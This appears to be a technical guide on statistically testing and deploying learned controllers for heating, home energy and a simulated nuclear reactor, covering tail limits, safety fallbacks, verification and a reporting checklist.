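1. Check the required constraints. List the events that the controller must almost never cause, such as a frozen pipe, and set the highest acceptable rate for each. A controller passes if the upper confidence limit on its rate is no higher than that.
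2. Check the tail limit. Choose a statistic, a maximum and a confidence level, for example a VaR 0.05 of at most 10 kelvin-hours per fortnight with 95% confidence. A controller passes if its upper bound is within the limit and fails if its lower bound is above it. Any other result is undecided.
3. Compare operating cost, using paired scenarios, among the controllers that passed both checks.

In the worked example of 100 episodes, with a limit of €20 on the VaR 0.05 of the penalty, the MPC would pass because its upper bound was €10. The learned policy's estimate was zero but its upper bound was €150, so its deployment would be undecided, and its €5 saving in operating cost would not count yet.

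If the result is undecided, the operator can run more episodes or keep the present controller. The number of extra episodes has to be in the plan beforehand, because a bad controller has up to a 10% chance of passing at least one of two tests at 95% confidence.

The drawback of this order is that a controller slightly over a limit is rejected however much it saves, so limits should be reserved for outcomes that no saving would justify. Milder violations should be penalised instead, with step 3 comparing total cost, including the penalty, rather than operating cost alone.

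### Absolute limits and "no worse than now"

An absolute limit is necessary when a violation can injure someone, break the law or destroy equipment, or when there is no current controller to compare with. IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, sets targets for protective equipment at four safety integrity levels (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the targets for functions that act only on demand, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. The last column below gives the number of demands without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below the upper end of the range.

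| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Engineers usually calculate this probability from the failure rates of components, which covers random hardware faults but not bad decisions by a neural network. For equipment in continuous use, HSE, the British safety regulator, gives one dangerous failure per billion hours as the lowest rate anyone can claim. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340,000 years.

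Putting the protection outside the learned policy is therefore more practical. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes among other arrangements a safety function without AI that protects equipment controlled by AI. The SIL target then applies to the safety function, but the policy still affects the risk through the number of demands it causes. Suppose the protection fails on one demand in 20. If the present controller triggers it once in ten years, a dangerous failure occurs about every 200 years. If a learned policy triggers it once a year, a dangerous failure occurs about every 20 years.

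The second edition of IEC 61508 is in force, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft published by BSI, the British standards body, applies directly to one class of AI software, and to another only together with additional requirements from a separate document.

For comfort or money, a learned controller often only needs to be no worse than the present controller, provided that the operator already accepts the present controller's results. The evaluator sets a margin in advance and requires the confidence bound on the paired difference to stay within it. A statistically insignificant difference does not by itself meet this requirement. In the Indiana house, the learned controller saved 2.8 percentage points more energy than the MPC, a difference that Mulayim and colleagues found was not significant. But the 95% interval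 ran from 25 points better to 20 points worse, so the data can't establish that the learned controller is at most, say, 5 points worse than the MPC.

Relative tests can also let performance worsen over successive controllers. If each of five successive controllers is 10% worse than the one before, the last is 61% worse than the original. Comparing every candidate with the original controller prevents this, as does adding an absolute ceiling. Scenarios in which no controller can satisfy the constraints belong in their own stratum, where only a relative test makes sense.

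### A home-energy test that two of five controllers passed

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, screened controllers for feasibility before comparing costs. They simulated a year of operation for a home in Wellington, New Zealand, with a heat pump, solar panels, a battery and an electric car. To pass, a controller had to charge the car to at least 80% by every departure. It also had to stay within a comfort budget of 14 kelvin-hours in at least 90% of weeks, and within a similar budget for missing charge. The forecasts were deliberately imperfect, with typical errors of 1.3 °C for temperature and 18% for solar power.

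| Controller | Annual cost (NZ$) | Hours outside comfort band | Weeks over comfort budget | Days with car undercharged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with guard | 3,266 | 103 | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| Fixed rules | 3,575 | 329 | 1.9% | 0 | Yes |
| MPC | 2,683 | 1,443 | 3.8% | 4 | No |
| PPO with correction | 3,062 | 726 | 29.6% | 0 | No |
| Plain PPO | 3,260 | 3,325 | 73.8% | 73 | No |

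The guard in the first row uses a model to predict the next step and changes the heating or charging if that step would breach a constraint. Of the two controllers that passed, the learned policy cost 8.6% less. The MPC, which did not pass, was cheaper still, by 18%, and would have ranked first on cost alone.

The MPC failed narrowly, because of the four undercharged departures. The published averages imply that the car was about one percentage point short each time, or a few kilometres of driving. Better weather forecasts would not have helped, since the MPC missed five departures even with perfect ones. It planned for an average driver who leaves at 08:00 and drives 9 km, while the simulated driver varied. Its comfort violations grew from 103 hours with perfect forecasts to 1,443 with imperfect ones, but they averaged only about 0.15 °C and stayed within the weekly limit. An owner who could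 accept four undercharged departures would choose differently, so the requirement of no missed departures needs its own justification.

A confidence bound would have changed the comfort result too. If the year's 52 full weeks are independent, the upper bounds on the share of weeks over budget are 5.6% for the learned policy, 8.8% for the fixed rules and 11.6% for the MPC. With a limit of 10%, the comfort result for the MPC is undecided.

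The learned results are averages over five training seeds. For plain PPO, the hours outside the comfort band ranged from 333 to 5,448. Four seeds broke the comfort limit and the fifth undercharged the car every day, so the average of 73 undercharged days matches none of the five policies. The guarded policy's hours outside the comfort band varied by at most one between seeds.

### A reactor controller with a fallback

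Much of the guarded policy's safety came from the guard. With perfect forecasts, removing the guard raised the hours outside the comfort band from 104 to 877 and left the car undercharged on 122 days. Adding the guard only after training gave 196 hours outside the band. Both Lagrange multipliers stayed at zero when the guard was on, so the penalty on violations never affected the policy that passed. An operator who tested the network without its guard, or replaced the guard after testing, would have tested a different controller from the one deployed.

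Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, measured the effect of such a safety layer in unfamiliar conditions, using a simulated nuclear reactor that raises and lowers its output with demand. The balance of power between the top and bottom of the core must stay within five percentage points of a reference value. An MPC with a nonlinear model controls the balance by adding boron or water, but a single solution can take up to a minute to compute. The researchers trained networks of four designs, with 20 seeds each, to imitate the MPC.

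Each network ran alone and then with a safety check. The check simulates the network's proposed inputs for the next 30 minutes and applies them if the limit holds throughout. Otherwise, the MPC makes that decision. In the unfamiliar tests, demand abruptly reversed direction, which never happened in training. The ranges below cover the averages of the four designs.

| Test | Network alone | With check and fallback |
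|---|---|---|
| Familiar: runs within the limit | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Familiar: cost relative to MPC | 1.07–1.17 | 1.05–1.09 |
| Unfamiliar: runs within the limit | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% |
| Unfamiliar: cost relative to MPC | 2.9–4.7 | 1.14–1.26 |
| Unfamiliar and infeasible for MPC: violation relative to MPC | 10–24 | 1.00 |

The last row covers demands that the MPC could not follow safely. On these demands, the networks alone had 10 to 24 times the MPC's violation, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times on familiar demands of this kind. For the other rows, the team kept only runs in which the MPC met the limit, so those tests can't show how often the MPC fails.

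A network's good results on familiar demands were therefore a poor guide to how it would behave alone in new conditions. The assembled controller, in which the MPC takes over whenever the network's proposal fails the check, did far better. It is also what an operator would install, so it is the controller to test. The report also has to include the fallback rate, because if every proposal failed the check, the MPC would make all the decisions and the assembled controller would look exactly as safe as the MPC.

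The MPC took over at 1.6% of steps in the familiar tests and 3.1% in the unfamiliar ones. The size of the training set suggests one decision every ten minutes, which would mean about five takeovers in each familiar two-day run and nine in each unfamiliar one. The assembled controller was 6.8 times faster than the MPC on average, but the reactor's computer must still be able to finish an MPC solution in time whenever the MPC takes over.

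Beja-Battais and colleagues point out that the check relies on an accurate simulation model and does not guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next decision. Testing the check with deliberate errors in its model would show how much such errors weaken the protection.

### What formal verification adds

A test run samples one sequence of sensor errors, whereas formal verification can calculate limits on a network's output for every input within a stated range. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots that drive between obstacles. At each state along a recorded path, it allows an error of up to 0.01 in every input and computes guaranteed limits on the robot's speed and turning rate. Sampling could not replace this calculation, because trying only the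 highest and lowest values of the 25 inputs would take about 34 million combinations and still miss the values in between.

The guarantee covers only the network's output. To judge safety, He et al. simulated nine actions within the computed limits over one control interval, and counted the state as safe if none brought the robot too close to an obstacle. This sampled check does not prove that the robot will avoid collisions over a whole run. It also assumes that the motion model is right, that real sensor errors stay within 0.01, and that the robot will meet states like the recorded ones. The calculation took 2.5 seconds per state, even though the networks had only 26 units per hidden layer.

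In 500 trials with a real robot, the best policy collided in 8.0% of runs, up from 1.7% in simulation. The share of states that counted as safe barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%, so it did not reflect the increase in collisions.

Part of the problem is that this share averages over states. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of states counted as safe. The published computing times imply about 90 states per run, so a rate of 99.2% means an average of 0.7 unsafe states per run. The share of runs with at least one unsafe state would be more useful for deciding whether to accept a policy.

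Verification can still reveal a weakness that average cost does not show. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, had 97.4% safe states, while the method with 99.1% safe states had an average cost of 1.52. The difference in cost is small compared with its variation between seeds, so the disagreement between the two rankings is only suggestive. In the acceptance procedure, verification works best as an extra requirement in step 1. A policy that fails it needs more work, and passing it does not replace the sampled tests.

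### From simulation to use

The first step is to run stress tests under conditions worse than any the operator expects. Yuan and colleagues moved the typical departure 2.6 hours earlier and the return five hours later, and tripled the length of the trip. With perfect forecasts, the MPC missed 14 departures in the year, up from five, while the controllers that had been feasible under the original conditions missed at most one. Stress tests should also include frozen sensors, lost connections and a fallback that fails to start. Their results need separate limits, because nobody knows how often such conditions occur and therefore how to weight them in an average.

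The policy can then run in parallel with the present controller, receiving live measurements and recording what it would have done. This reveals inputs outside the training range, slow computations and proposed actions that a safety check would reject. It can't reveal the consequences of the policy's own actions, because the present controller keeps the system in familiar states. In the Indiana house, both controllers planned the heating power but could only send a temperature setting to the thermostat. The thermostat used its own sensor in another place and often stopped the heating early, a problem that appears only when the new controller acts.

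The learned policy should therefore run next in a few buildings or for a few hours a day, with a simple limit that it cannot override. Mulayim and colleagues blocked any setting below 17 °C for both controllers. The operator should decide in advance how many acceptable episodes justify each expansion and which result would require a return to the old controller.

Their study in *Applied Energy* also shows how hard field results are to interpret. The MPC ran in early 2023 and the learned controller in early 2025, and each provided 23 usable days. The learned controller's higher saving came partly from a colder house, which averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.1 °C under MPC. Adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 8.0% for the learned controller and 11.3% for the MPC, and the difference was again not significant.

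The study's comfort scale estimates the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied, and practitioners usually accept about 10%. The learned controller averaged 13.5%, with a maximum of 29.2%, while the MPC averaged 9.9%, with a maximum of 24.7%. Two of the three complaints under the learned controller came when the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for part of the day. A temperature limit set at that preference would not have been violated in either case, so an operator should collect complaints as well as sensor data.

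After deployment, the operator has to monitor the tail as well as the average. Suppose 100 houses run a policy with an accepted rate of one over-budget fortnight in 100. If nothing is wrong, the chance of four or more houses going over budget in the same fortnight is 1.8%. Over a heating season of 13 fortnights, an alarm set at four houses would have about a 21% chance of going off falsely at least once, and an alarm set at five about 4%. Houses share weather, so the real false-alarm rates would be higher, and the operator should compare cold fortnights with other cold fortnights.

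The fallback rate can give an earlier warning because it can rise without a violation. In the reactor study, it doubled when the demands became unfamiliar, although over 98% of those runs stayed within the limit.

The fallback needs regular testing because a fault in equipment that rarely acts can stay hidden. HSE notes that the probability of a safety system failing on demand grows until someone finds and repairs the fault. In an example from The 61508 Association, a pressure shut-off system reduced the risk by a factor of 777. That factor fell to 295 when the calculation included more failures with a shared cause and yearly tests that miss some faults.

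Any change to the network, the safety check, the fallback, the sensors or the equipment calls for a retest. If a policy keeps learning, the test covers only an earlier version. The learned controller in Indiana updated itself every night, and most of its parameters were still changing when the trial ended. Its model had drifted so far that it predicted sunshine would cool the house. If a command is lost, such a policy may also learn from an action that never happened, so Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading each setting back from the thermostat before using the data for learning. An operator can also freeze the policy in use, train updates separately and test each one before installing it.

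### When strict limits protect a worse controller

A strict tail limit can exclude useful learned policies if it is not also applied to existing controllers. In the Brussels tests by Liebeskind and colleagues, a limit of 10 kelvin-hours per episode would reject SAC at weight 2 but leave the thermostat-style controller running, even though that controller had more than four times the violation and used more electricity.

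The remedy is to run the present controller through the same test as the learned policy and publish the result. If the present controller fails, the operator can relax the limit for every controller, or keep the limit as a goal and meanwhile install the best candidate that is no worse than the present controller. If the limit protects comfort in a healthy household, replacing the thermostat with SAC would be reasonable. If it protects against injury, the present controller's failure is a reason to add protection immediately, whether or not the learned policy is deployed.

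Existing controllers have one legitimate advantage, their operating record. A thermostat that has run in 1,000 houses for ten winters has a record of 10,000 house-winters, including events no test designer thought of. But this record is evidence only if somebody logged the violations.

Small tests also reject good policies by chance. If the limit on the violation rate is 1% and the test requires 299 clean episodes, a policy with a true rate of 0.1% fails 26% of the time. With 1,000 episodes and up to four violations allowed, it fails less than 1% of the time, and the test protects against bad policies at least as well. In simulation, running a larger test is usually better than loosening the limit.

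### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Population, strata and their shares, number of episodes, separation of training, tuning and test data |
| Controllers | Versions, tuning effort, number of training seeds, rule for choosing among policies |
| Information | Forecasts, measurements and models available to each controller |
| Safety layers | Guard, check and fallback as installed, with the share of steps and of episodes in which each one acted |
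| Limits | Required constraints, tail statistic, tail fraction, confidence level, and the date when they were fixed |
| Violations | Rate, depth and duration for each constraint, in physical units |
| Penalty price | Value, source, and the range of prices over which the ranking holds |
| Distribution | Stacked cost and penalty, exceedance curve, share of episodes without a penalty, paired differences |
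| Uncertainty | Confidence bounds, any assumed maximum cost, spread between seeds |
| Failures | Early endings, solver failures, missed time limits, diverged training runs, and any excluded data |
| Present controller | Its results on the same scenarios |
| Stress tests and verification | Conditions tested, error ranges, and assumptions behind any proof |
| Decision | Pass, fail or undecided at each step, then the cost of the controllers that passed |
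| Use | Stages of deployment, alarm thresholds, conditions for switching back, changes that require a retest |
| Data | Operating cost and violations for every episode and controller, in a file that readers can re-score |
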